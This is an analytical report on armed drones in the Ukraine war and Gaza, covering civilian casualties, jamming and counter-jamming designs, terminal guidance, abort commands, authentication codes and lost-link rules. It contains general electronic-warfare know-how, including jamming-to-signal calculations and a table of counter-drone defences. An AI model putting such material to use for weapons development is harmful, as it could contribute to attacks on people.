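### Civilian casualties in 2026

The toll has risen since those investigations. Short-range drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in the first half of 2026, up from 218 killed and 1,511 injured a year earlier, according to the UN figures in the Reuters report. In July they killed 111 and injured 710, the worst month for casualties from these weapons since the full-scale invasion began, according to the mission's data reported in Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026).

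The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine published the latest monthly figures in *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026). In October, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380, about 19 percent of all civilian casualties. Long-range missiles and drones killed 177 people, and glide bombs killed 92. These figures do not separate drones under a pilot's control from those with terminal guidance or full autonomy, but the mission said in its 2025 bulletin that most short-range drones carried live cameras.

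Casualties in Kherson region fell in October, to 6 killed and 105 injured by all weapons. The mission thinks a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson city, may partly explain the fall. During the ceasefire, the mission documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in the region, although mines continued to injure people. The evidence covers only a short period in one region, but it suggests that commanders on both sides could stop their units from attacking when they chose to.

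### Gaza

Israeli soldiers have given similar accounts of quadcopters in Gaza. In July 2025, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published *Like a video game*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with seven soldiers and officers. They said troops manually flew commercial quadcopters and dropped grenades on Palestinians, including children, to keep them out of areas the army had ordered people to leave. One soldier who had served in Rafah said most of the people his battalion killed this way were unarmed, while the battalion's reports listed all of the dead as terrorists.

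Nizam Mamode, a British surgeon who had worked in a Gaza hospital, testified to a House of Commons committee in November 2024 that patients, some of them children, had told him quadcopters came down after a bombing and shot them. The Israeli military denies deliberately attacking civilians.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Kherson. The soldiers were describing their own side's conduct and had little to gain by inventing it, but they spoke anonymously, and there is no comparable public collection of drone footage that investigators have matched to places and victims. Surgeons can confirm a wound but usually not who caused it. If the soldier's account of the reports is right, it shows a weakness in keeping a human in the loop, because the army's records would show that a person approved each attack on a "terrorist".

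### Armed ground robots

Most ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies to the front or bring wounded soldiers back. The armed ones are small tracked or wheeled vehicles that carry either a machine gun or a large explosive charge. The crew drives the explosive-carrying vehicles up to a bunker and sets off the charge. An operator steers by video and normally decides when to fire. Ground robots lose radio contact more easily than aircraft because hills and buildings block signals close to the ground, so crews sometimes fly a drone overhead to relay the signal.

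Ground robots are slow and often get stuck, but their attacks are easier to call off. A robot can stand still while its operator looks again or asks a superior. A hovering quadcopter drains its battery, and a pilot who breaks off a first-person-view drone's attack to spare someone often loses the drone, because many of these drones carry too little battery power to fly home. An operator loses less by stopping a ground robot, although one that stops with a live explosive charge on board is still dangerous to anyone who comes near it.

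In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in Kharkiv region, with dozens of robots and drones and no infantry. In July 2025 another Ukrainian unit, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, claimed that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. By its account, flying drones and explosive ground robots attacked a fortified position in the same region. After one robot blew up at a dugout and another approached, the surviving soldiers signalled that they wanted to surrender, and drones guided them to Ukrainian lines.

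Both the story and the video come from the brigade, which wanted the credit, and edited footage cannot show that no infantry was nearby. The surrender itself is quite believable, because soldiers had been surrendering to drones for some time. People had to take the prisoners in at the end, so the machines did not complete the capture alone.

### How a person surrenders to a machine

In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on the island of Failaka tried to surrender to an American reconnaissance drone because they had learned that naval gunfire followed its appearance. In late 2022 Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a quadcopter. They were to arrange the surrender in advance through a hotline, raise their hands when the drone came, and follow it to Ukrainian troops.

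In May 2023, Ukrainian drones attacked a trench near Bakhmut held by a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin. He had not arranged to surrender, but he gestured to the drone above him to plead for his life, according to the Wall Street Journal, which interviewed him in captivity. The Ukrainian crew understood, stopped attacking, and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. He crossed the ground between the two armies under Russian fire and became a prisoner.

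A soldier can surrender to a drone only if its operator is watching and the picture is clear enough to show empty hands or an abandoned rifle. The operator also has to reply, because a soldier who gets no answer may well run or pick up his rifle again, and then he no longer appears to be surrendering. Drones have few ways to reply, such as a note, a loudspeaker or an agreed movement. If a second pilot or an artillery crew is aiming at the same trench, the operator must be able to reach them quickly as well as call off the first drone. Someone must then guide the prisoner, perhaps for longer than one battery lasts, to soldiers who expect him.

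A drone without a video link, like the quadcopters in Kokhanovskyy's account, fails at the first of these steps. Software might learn to recognise raised hands, but it would also have to cope with smoke, wounded people who cannot raise their hands, and soldiers who pretend to surrender.

A drone operator may see a person signal that he is unarmed and attack him anyway. In October 2024, a 68-year-old man was driving home with his wife from buying vegetables in Antonivka when he noticed a drone following their car, so he stopped and got out. He told the monitoring mission that he pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show that he was unarmed, and that the operator dropped a shell on him as he did so. He survived.

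One drone crew spared Anitin, an enemy soldier, while another attacked a civilian with his shopping in Antonivka. Both crews could see the man pleading with the drone and could hold their fire. A working stop command protects people only if whoever controls it is willing to use it. It is still worth building into a weapon, because Anitin would probably have died without one, but it would not have protected the Kherson residents whom pilots attacked on purpose.

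The video link that let pilots aim at civilians also helped the victims a little afterwards, because it gave investigators evidence of what the pilots had seen. Human Rights Watch wants armies to keep flight logs for every drone and show them to investigators.

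## How an enemy neutralises a drone and how drones are built to withstand it

The radio link that lets a pilot see and steer is the easiest part of most drones to attack. Armies in Ukraine came to rely on jamming as their main defence against small drones, and drone makers responded with designs that jamming affects less. Only some of these designs keep the pilot in control, and able to stop the attack, until impact.

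### Which part of the drone each defence attacks

An ordinary first-person-view drone uses two radio signals, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that carries video back. *Exposing UAS Vulnerabilities via Electronic Warfare*, a chapter in an open textbook from Kansas State University, gives the "cardinal rule" that you jam the receiver and not the transmitter. Jamming therefore has to reach the drone to block the commands, but to block the video it has to reach the pilot's antenna, which may be many kilometres away. A pilot may therefore still see the target for a while after losing the ability to steer away from it.

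Many drones also have a receiver for satellite navigation. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, describes an experiment in which jamming the receiver made a drone drift and stopped it from finding its way home. A spoofed drone still calculates a position and navigates by it, but the position is wrong. Satellite signals are easy to drown out or imitate because they come from about 20,000 km away and are very faint when they arrive.

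| Defence | What it attacks | Drones it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | The drone's command receiver or the pilot's video receiver | Drones on a fibre-optic cable; drones that no longer need a pilot |
| Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation | The drone's navigation receiver | Drones that a pilot steers by video; drones that navigate by camera |
| Killing the pilot | The person who makes the decisions | Drones already locked onto a target; autonomous drones in flight |
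| Guns and nets | The rotors and airframe | Drones that fly too high or too fast, or where there is no net |
| Interceptor drones | The airframe, by collision or explosion | Drones too fast to catch |
| Lasers | The airframe, by heat, or the camera | Drones behind cloud, smoke or terrain |
| High-power microwaves | The electronics | Drones out of range |

Armies can find a drone's pilot by locating the radio transmitter, but a pilot who steers through a cable sends no radio signal. If the pilot is killed, an ordinary drone will probably crash, but one that has locked onto a target will carry on without the person best placed to call it off.

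A laser has to stay on one spot on a drone long enough to burn through it or set it alight, so it deals with drones one at a time. A microwave weapon disrupts or burns out circuits with a strong pulse, and can hit several drones at once. Both can work against drones that have no radio link. Julian Röpcke, a military analyst at the German newspaper Bild, told the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal in 2026 that electromagnetic pulses could be used against cable-guided drones, but that armies had not yet mastered the equipment.

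### Why links tend to fail close to the target

Jamming works if it is strong enough at the receiver compared with the signal that the receiver is trying to pick up. Engineers call this comparison the jamming-to-signal ratio. In free space, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the operator and the jammer have equal antennas, the ratio is

$$\frac{J}{S}=\frac{P_J}{P_O}\times\left(\frac{d_O}{d_J}\right)^2$$

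where $P_J$ is the jammer's power, $P_O$ is the operator's power, and $d_J$ and $d_O$ are their distances from the drone. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of course slides, has the same formula upside down, as signal over jamming.

Suppose an operator with a 1-watt transmitter is 10 km from the drone, and a 10-watt jammer is 1 km from it. The jammer has ten times the power, and being ten times closer makes its signal another 100 times stronger at the drone. The jamming is therefore 1,000 times as strong as the commands, or 30 decibels stronger (every 10 decibels is a factor of ten).

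Suppose this jammer stands beside the target, 11 km from the operator, and the drone flies straight from the operator to the target. When the drone has flown 1 km, the jamming is only a tenth as strong as the commands. They are equally strong at about 2.6 km. At 10 km the jamming is 1,000 times as strong, and with 100 metres to go it is almost 120,000 times as strong. The operator would need a 1,000-watt transmitter to match the jammer at the 10 km mark, and the jamming would be stronger again as soon as the drone flew closer to the target.

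A link can keep working even when the jamming is as strong as the wanted signal. In one U.S. Air Force Academy practice problem, the radio works as long as the wanted signal is at least 6 percent as strong as the jamming. In the example above, a radio like that would keep its link until the drone had flown about 6.2 km, which is a big improvement but still nearly 5 km short of the target.

The free-space formula also ignores hills, buildings and the ground. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) used a formula for antennas near the ground, where signals weaken with roughly the fourth power of distance. With antennas at equal heights, this formula gives a ratio of 100,000 for the same powers and distances. The free-space formula is more accurate for a drone high in the air, and the near-ground formula for a ground robot. Warrington argued that soldiers pay too much attention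 to the jammer's strength and too little to the distance between the two ends of the link they want to jam.

In Ukraine, Russian units often protect valuable equipment by placing portable jammers beside it. These jammers cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, according to Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Russian units also use larger jammers that cover much wider areas. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukraine's own jamming also frequently interferes with its drones.

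The link is most likely to fail in the last few seconds of an attack, which is also when the pilot has the best view and might notice that the soldier below has raised his hands or that the truck is an ambulance. An ordinary drone that loses its link usually crashes without hitting the target. A drone that can finish the attack by itself will still hit the target, and the pilot can no longer call it off.

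### Keeping the link: better radios and fibre-optic cable

The most direct response is a radio that is harder to jam. In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch channels together in an order the enemy does not know. In spread-spectrum radio, the transmitter spreads a message thinly over a wide band, and the receiver uses a shared code to reassemble it, which also spreads out the jamming. Both ends must stay synchronised, and according to the Kansas State textbook, the equipment may cost too much for small drones.

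Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, tested another method on a small wheeled robot. The robot kept two Wi-Fi connections open on different bands and switched to the other when it detected jamming. It recovered in 141 milliseconds on average, during which a drone flying at 30 metres a second would cover only about 4 metres. The robot strayed from its path 79 percent less than one that had to disconnect and reconnect. But it was driving round a one-metre square, and the jammer sent a steady tone on one band. Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that a jammer following the link from band to band can defeat the method.

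A better radio lets the operator abort an attack for as long as the radio works. It does not weaken human control, because the signal it protects can carry an order to attack or to stop.

A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam. The cable, which is thinner than fishing line, trails behind the drone and carries commands to it and a very clear picture back to the operator. Russia first used these drones on a large scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed the border into its Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. The Ukrainian force depended on one supply route, which the drones watched and attacked. A Ukrainian medic said that "our logistics just collapsed". The force withdrew in March 2025, though the drones were probably not the only reason. Their use soon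 spread along the rest of the front. Within months of starting to copy them, Ukraine had approved more than 80 designs of its own, and one Ukrainian unit has a model that reaches about 40 km.

The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can steer it away from the target until the moment of impact. The enemy cannot jam the order to stop, so in this respect the pilot has more control than the pilot of an ordinary radio drone. These drones show that a weapon can resist jamming without taking decisions away from people.

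The main drawbacks of fibre-optic drones are their cost and the risk that the cable will break. Good fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre in 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026). The cable for one drone with a 30 km range can now cost nearly $1,000, and some manufacturers have gone back to wireless control or to Starlink satellite terminals, which cost about $300. A Starlink terminal lets the operator abort, but it also lets a private company cut the link. The Kyiv Independent reports an even steeper rise in fibre prices, from about $300 to $2,500 for a 50 km spool, while a radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. The price rise hurts Russia more than Ukraine because Russia has invested more heavily in cable. If fibre stays expensive, armies will have a financial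 reason to choose software instead, even though cable gives them better control.

### Doing without the link: cameras, terminal guidance and autonomy

Jamming or spoofing satellite signals does not throw a drone off course if it navigates by camera, as the one that crashed in Zaporizhzhia did. According to CSIS, Ukrainian long-range drones need this or a similar method to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports on smaller drones that also navigate by landmarks.

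A drone that navigates by following landmarks with a camera can still carry a radio that lets a person order it to abort. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, flies parts of its route by itself, but a person mostly steers its final approach. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna for receiving orders. Its builders could have added one without making its navigation easier to jam, though it would have added cost and given the enemy a possible way into the drone's systems.

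With terminal guidance, software steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight, where the link to the pilot tends to fail. Breaking Defense (2025) puts this stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres. A jammer that covers 200 to 300 metres no longer protects the target if the pilot can lock on from outside that zone.

At 30 metres a second, a drone takes between 3 and 33 seconds to fly that distance. CSIS describes one guidance system that lets the pilot make small corrections after lock-on as long as the link holds, but the jamming that made guidance necessary is likely to break the link. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone that carried on towards its target after losing its signal. The footage came from Russians who had intercepted the drone's video, so the drone was evidently still transmitting after its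 pilot had lost control of it.

How much this matters depends mostly on the distance at which the pilot locks on. Three seconds before impact, even a pilot with a perfect link would struggle to notice a mistake and react. But people can walk into view if the drone still has half a minute to fly, and a pilot who locks on from a kilometre away also chooses the target from a worse picture. Locking on from further away helps a drone survive jamming but makes the pilot's choice of target less reliable.

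Full autonomy removes the need for a pilot during the search as well. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communications, notes that a jammed autonomous drone continues its mission but its ground station can no longer influence it. Before the jamming starts, the operator can still order the drone to stop if it has a receiver and is on a part of its route where the signal is strong enough. If it has no receiver, the operator cannot stop it after launch, even if the enemy never jams anything.

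Designers can leave out the receiver to save money and weight, or to prevent an enemy from using it to send false orders, but they do not need to leave it out to withstand jamming. A drone that can complete its mission without receiving any messages can still carry a receiver for an abort order. If jamming blocks that order, the drone performs no worse than it would have without a receiver.

### How much jamming and guidance change the results

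The most quoted figures come from Bondar's study. She reports that autonomous navigation in the final approach raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, and that one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting high success rates. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* notes that Bondar once advised the Ukrainian government.

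The figures are also hard to reconcile. CSIS says guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent would make success three and a half to eight times more likely, so the claim fits only the bottom of that range. In the same study, front-line operators put the success rate of most small drone missions at 10 to 15 percent, and that of very skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent. Compared with those pilots, guidance would roughly double the success rate, so some of the larger gain may come from making up for poor piloting rather than from beating jamming. The study doesn't separate the two effects, and it counts a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success.

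A former member of a drone unit in Ukraine, writing in War on the Rocks, found by his own count that 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target and exploded properly. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions his unit turned down in advance because of weather, technical faults or interference. He had no commercial interest in a guidance system, but his count covers only the operations he saw. Figures for lost drones also leave out some of the effect of jamming, because crews do not launch when they know the link will fail.

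None of these sources compared similar crews attacking similar targets with and without guidance. Guided drones were also rare at the time. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000, or about 0.5 percent, definitely had AI guidance. Guidance probably helps substantially, but "70 to 80 percent" is best treated as an estimate from people who believe in the technology.

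Figures for losses to jamming have similar problems. The Ukrainian Air Force reported that 23 of the 105 long-range drones that Russia launched on 2 October 2024 were "lost" to electronic warfare, and 50 of 110 on the night of 1 December, according to Odessa Journal's *Russian strike drones are increasingly getting lost during attacks* (2024). The share rose from 22 to 45 percent, but this compares only two nights, and the air force has an interest in showing that its defences work. The totals also include decoys, which may not have been aimed at a target. Barajas and colleagues cite an estimate from other publications that 10,000 drones are lost each month in the war, mostly to jamming and spoofing.

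The Ukrainian military's data on GMLRS, an American rocket that steers partly by satellite navigation, is more persuasive because an army has less reason to exaggerate the failure of its own weapon, although bad results can support a request for better ones. The share of rockets that hit their targets fell from nearly 70 percent in 2022 to around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 percent in 2025, according to *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, Militarnyi's report on a study by the British defence think tank RUSI. Jamming accounts for only part of the fall, because Russian air defences also became better at shooting the rockets down. The 10 percent in the headline also measures the combined effect of all Russian defences.

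### Stopping a drone that jamming cannot stop

A drone without a radio link still has to fly to its target, and it is usually small and fragile. A net can catch it, a bullet can break a rotor, and smoke can hide the target from its camera. Ukrainian troops have protected themselves from fibre-optic drones with nets, shelters and tunnels, and the Ukrainian military expert Pavlo Narozhnyi also recommends small arms, smoke screens and cutting the cable. These defences work whether a person or software is flying the drone, except that cutting the cable only works on drones that have one.

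This is hard to do reliably over a large area. Unlike a jammer, which can protect everything within its radius, a net protects only what is behind it, and a soldier has a few seconds to hit a small, fast target. In March 2026 a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Alex wrote that neither side had invented a proper countermeasure to fibre-optic drones, the news agency UNIAN reported.

Mykhailo Fedorov was more optimistic about a gun turret that finds an incoming drone, tracks it and calculates its path. A soldier then presses a button to authorise the shot. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*, a Polish news report, says that more than ten Ukrainian units had the turret. Fedorov was promoting a government programme, and he gave no hit rate. He and Alex may both be right, because the turret can be promising in those units without solving the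 problem for the whole front. In Lebanon, where Hezbollah has attacked Israeli soldiers with fibre-optic drones, Israel has used nets and computerised gun sights while working on a laser system called Iron Beam.

Interceptor drones can cover more ground. Ukraine counted over 3,500 drones of various types destroyed by its interceptors in May 2026, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, a summary of an analysis by the Ukrainian site Texty. Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began shooting down fewer drones. Texty's journalists blamed Ukrainian leaders for failing to anticipate the faster drones.

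Jet engines and fibre-optic cable both make a drone harder for the enemy to stop, and neither affects the operator's ability to stop it. Armies therefore have several ways to get a drone past enemy defences before they have to consider giving up the abort command.

### Drones that jamming sends off course

A jammed drone's explosives can still go off. A small drone that loses its radio link near the front usually comes down within a few kilometres, but a long-range drone that can no longer determine its position can fly on for hours.

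Drones have repeatedly strayed into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland because Ukraine attacks Russian ports and oil terminals near their borders. In August 2025 a drone crashed in Estonia, and the head of the country's security service said that Russian jamming had probably diverted a Ukrainian drone from targets inside Russia, according to The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025). On 23 March 2026 another crashed near a lake in Lithuania. Two days later one came down in a Latvian village and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia, without interrupting the electricity supply. OSW, a Polish government-funded research centre, considered Russian electronic warfare the likely cause in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026).

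In May, drones reached Rezekne in Latvia, nearly 50 km from the Russian border. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that air defences did not stop them, and that the defence minister and then the prime minister resigned in the political crisis that followed. Helsinki Airport halted operations on 15 May. Four days later, a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia with a missile. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) says the drone was probably Ukrainian and that there was heavy Russian spoofing and jamming at the time.

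Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had diverted the drones into Latvia on purpose, but there is little evidence for that. Steering a drone to a chosen place by spoofing is much harder than making it lose its way, and Western officials had called the March incidents accidents, according to a news report reposted in the Facultad de Ingeniería del Ejército's *Varios drones ucranianos impactaron en tres estados bálticos*. Some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, and small errors add up over such a distance. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also points out that few of the hundreds of drones launched towards north-western Russia strayed into these countries. Russia relies heavily on jamming because it has too few conventional air defences for the number of drones it faces, so more drones will probably stray as Ukraine launches more.

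Estonian ministers publicly told Ukraine to control its drones better, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia's electronic warfare sent it there*. Ukrainian officials declined to tell CSIS how operators communicate with long-range drones during the final approach, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone could have ordered the stray drones to turn back or destroy themselves.

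A drone that resists spoofing is safer for people living near its route, because it is more likely to go where its operators sent it. Navigation by camera could therefore have protected people in Latvia and Estonia as well as helping Ukraine to hit its targets. It would not protect people near the intended target if the operators had picked the wrong place or the situation there had changed, so an abort command would still matter for them.

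## Abort commands and lost links

An abort command is an order, sent after launch, that makes a weapon break off its attack, land or destroy itself harmlessly. For an abort to work, somebody must notice that the attack is a mistake, and somebody with authority must agree to stop it. The order must then reach the weapon and pass a check that it is genuine. The weapon must also have enough time left and somewhere safe to go. If each of these six conditions were met 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the abort would work only about 53 percent of the time.

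### Where an abort can fail

Often an abort command is no use because the people who could send it think the attack is justified. On 29 August 2021 an American Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, attacked a white Toyota near Kabul airport because the US military believed the car was carrying explosives. The missile killed ten civilians. A military investigation blamed errors rather than criminal negligence, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

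If someone does notice, it has to be clear who may give the order to abort. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), by the University of Pennsylvania physicist Sherman Frankel, proposes that different people hold the launch and destruct controls in any unit that may not decide on a launch by itself. That way, someone who launches a missile without permission cannot also prevent its destruction. But if a government gives a lower level the authority to launch, Frankel argued, it must also give that level the authority to destroy. By the same logic, a drone crew that can attack without asking permission should also be able to abort on its own.

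A pilot who must ask a commander before aborting an attack has to notice a mistake earlier. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second, the pilot needs 4 seconds to recognise a mistake, the commander takes 10 seconds to answer, and the abort order takes 1 second to send and carry out. The drone covers 450 metres in those 15 seconds. If a jammer beside the target cuts the link over the last 300 metres, the mistake must be visible to the pilot when the drone is still 750 metres from the target. If the pilot could abort without asking, 450 metres would be enough.

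Links can also fail in only one direction. In May 2009 a Predator, a smaller American drone, lost the return link that carried its data to the ground, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). When this happens, the crew may still be able to send orders, but cannot see what the aircraft is doing or whether an order has worked. The Predator never returned, and the Air Force did not find the wreckage.

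Even a crew with full control of a weapon needs somewhere to land or crash it. A US Air Force accident report describes a Reaper whose generator failed. The crew programmed a route to an emergency landing team and switched off the satellite link to save the battery. By the time the landing team took control, the battery was too weak for a safe landing, so their superiors told them to crash the aircraft in the mountains. Over a city, there may be no empty land nearby, and a small drone may not have enough battery left to reach any.

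### How a weapon recognises a genuine order

A weapon that accepts abort commands needs a way to reject false ones from the enemy. This check is called authentication, and a simple version works like a password. Before launch, the operator and the weapon store the same long random number. The weapon aborts only if it receives that number in flight.

Frankel proposed an abort code of 32 binary digits, which gives about 4.3 billion possibilities. A computer could transmit all of them quickly, so the weapon must limit the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, an enemy has about one chance in 43 million of guessing the code. Each weapon should also have its own code. Otherwise an enemy who recorded one abort command could replay it to stop every other drone of the same type.

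Operators need to change the codes from time to time in case a spy has copied them, but an eavesdropper might intercept a new code when it is sent. Frankel suggested using a "one-time pad", a second random number that the sender and receiver already hold. The sender compares the code with the pad, digit by digit, and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. If the code is 011010 and the pad is 110110, the message is 010011, which looks random to anyone without the pad. The receiver compares the message with the pad in the same way to recover 011010. Both then have to discard the pad, because using it twice would give information away.

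An authentication code protects a weapon against forged orders, but not against jamming. Jamming can stop a real order from arriving, or garble enough digits that the weapon rejects it, and the enemy can do either without knowing the code. Repeating the message helps a little, and Frankel's calculations allowed for sending each code six times.

If the operator transmits only when something is wrong, the weapon cannot distinguish enemy jamming from normal silence. The operator's equipment therefore has to send regular signals, so that the weapon can treat a long enough gap as a failed link.

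### What a weapon does when its link fails

The lost-link rule is what a weapon is programmed to do after such a gap. Each of the five basic rules gives the enemy a different reason to jam the link.

| Lost-link rule | What the enemy gains by jamming | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The attack fails | The drone may lack fuel or be unable to navigate, and it brings a live weapon back over its own side |
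| Land | The attack fails, and the enemy may capture the drone | Passers-by may find a live explosive |
| Circle and wait | The attack is late, and the drone is easier to shoot down | The drone needs another rule for when its fuel runs out |
| Self-destruct | The enemy destroys the drone without firing a shot | Debris may hit people below, and a short fault can destroy an expensive aircraft |
| Continue the attack | Very little | Nobody can call off a mistaken attack |

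Designers can combine these rules. A drone might circle for a minute in case the link comes back, then fly home, and destroy itself over empty ground if it cannot get there. It might also follow one rule before the operator chooses a target and another afterwards, as drones with terminal guidance effectively do.

Large reusable drones that lose contact with their operators normally try to restore it. On one type of Predator, the procedure was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until contact resumed. This only works if the rest of the aircraft is working. A Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact in April 2009, failed to return to base and crashed, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). In June 2015 a fuel leak on another Predator caught fire and damaged the data link, the electrical system and the flight controls. US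 Air Force investigators concluded that the damage had prevented the aircraft from flying the route set for a lost link. In September 2017 a third Predator lost its link, and US Air Force investigators could not explain why the crew never regained contact.

These accident reports cannot show how often lost-link rules fail, because investigators write them only when an aircraft crashes or disappears, not when it loses contact and returns.

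The best-known failure happened on 13 September 2009, when an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding to its controllers and flew on towards Tajikistan. *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), the statement US Air Forces Central issued that day, said that a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring the drone down and that it hit a mountain. There were no reports of civilian casualties. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, a spokesman insisted that the order to fire came only after the crew had tried everything else. The article called the incident the first time a human pilot had to shoot down a stray drone.

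According to military documents leaked later, an F-15E fighter hit the Reaper's engine with a missile. The drone's controller then regained the link at the last minute and steered the drone into the mountainside. *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) relayed this account from the New York Times.

It is unclear why the Reaper did not circle or go home. Loss of contact should have triggered an emergency routine, according to Christian Fighter Pilot's *US Fighter Shoots Down Friendly*, a blog post that relies on Aviation Week. At the time, the Air Force said it did not know how or why the crew had lost control, and it promised an investigation, according to Security Management's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*.

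Russia did something similar on 5 October 2024, when it shot down its own S-70, a large stealth drone that had been in development for ten years. The drone had flown into Ukrainian territory, according to RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024), and British defence intelligence believed that the Russians had lost control of it, according to Kostina and Kizilov's *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone* (2024). Shooting down your own weapon is a last resort that works even if the weapon's receiver has failed, but it requires a fighter or an air-defence crew within reach. It also takes time. The Reaper was nearly across the border when the Americans shot it down, and nobody could shoot down a small drone in the last ten seconds before it reaches its target.

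### Stopping unless told to continue

Periodic authorisation reverses the "continue" rule, because the weapon stops unless it keeps receiving permission. A failed link then has the same effect as an abort command, so the operator doesn't have to get a message through a jammer to prevent an attack.

American nuclear bomber crews followed a simple version of this principle in the 1950s. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1958 essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, explained that crews took off with orders to return to base unless they were instructed to continue to their targets. Under this "fail-safe" procedure, crews needed permission once, at a set point, whereas periodic authorisation requires it repeatedly. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that crews flew towards the fail-safe point without knowing whether they were on an exercise or going to war.

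Wohlstetter saw that the procedure also affected the decision to launch. A president could launch bombers on an ambiguous warning, because they would turn round by themselves. Wohlstetter expected governments to wait for much clearer evidence before firing a missile, because they had no dependable way to recall it. A weapon that is easy to stop is therefore easier to launch, and some of the safety may be lost if operators start sending it after doubtful targets.

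If a weapon needs a new permission message every half second, a short burst of interference can end its mission. An interval of ten seconds makes a drone more useful near a jammer, but it also lets a drone flying at 30 metres a second travel up to 300 metres after the link fails, which may be far enough to finish the attack. Until the interval runs out, the drone behaves like one that continues unless told to stop.

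### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers to show what the choice depends on. An army launches 100 drones. The link fails on 60 of them, and operators would want to abort 5 of the 100. Assume for now that link failures are independent of whether the operator would want to abort, that operators notice every mistake, and that an abort works whenever the link does.

| | Launches | Continue unless told to stop | Periodic authorisation |
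|---|---|---|---|
| Link works, attack wanted | 38 | Attack goes ahead | Attack goes ahead |
| Link works, attack unwanted | 2 | Operator aborts | Operator withholds permission |
| Link fails, attack wanted | 57 | Attack goes ahead | Mission lost |
| Link fails, attack unwanted | 3 | Attack goes ahead | Drone stops |

The "continue" rule leaves 3 unwanted attacks that nobody can recall. Periodic authorisation leaves none, but it loses 57 missions that the army wanted. Periodic authorisation is therefore the better rule if one unwanted attack is more than 19 times as bad as one lost mission.

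In general, let $p$ be the share of launches that the operator would want to abort and $q$ the share in which the link fails. Let $U$ be the harm of an unwanted attack and $M$ the cost of a lost mission. Periodic authorisation is better if

$$p\,q\,U>(1-p)\,q\,M,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{U}{M}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The link-loss rate $q$ cancels out because heavy jamming increases the missions lost under periodic authorisation and the unwanted attacks under the "continue" rule in the same proportion. An army therefore can't justify the "continue" rule just by pointing out that its links fail often.

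The result is much more sensitive to $p$. If operators would want to abort only 1 percent of launches, an unwanted attack has to be 99 times as bad as a lost mission. If they would want to abort 20 percent, it has to be only 4 times as bad. Outsiders do not know the real percentage, and armies may not either. An attack that kills ten civilians would pass any of these thresholds if the lost mission were one cheap drone sortie. The comparison is closer if the mission would have stopped an assault on the army's own soldiers.

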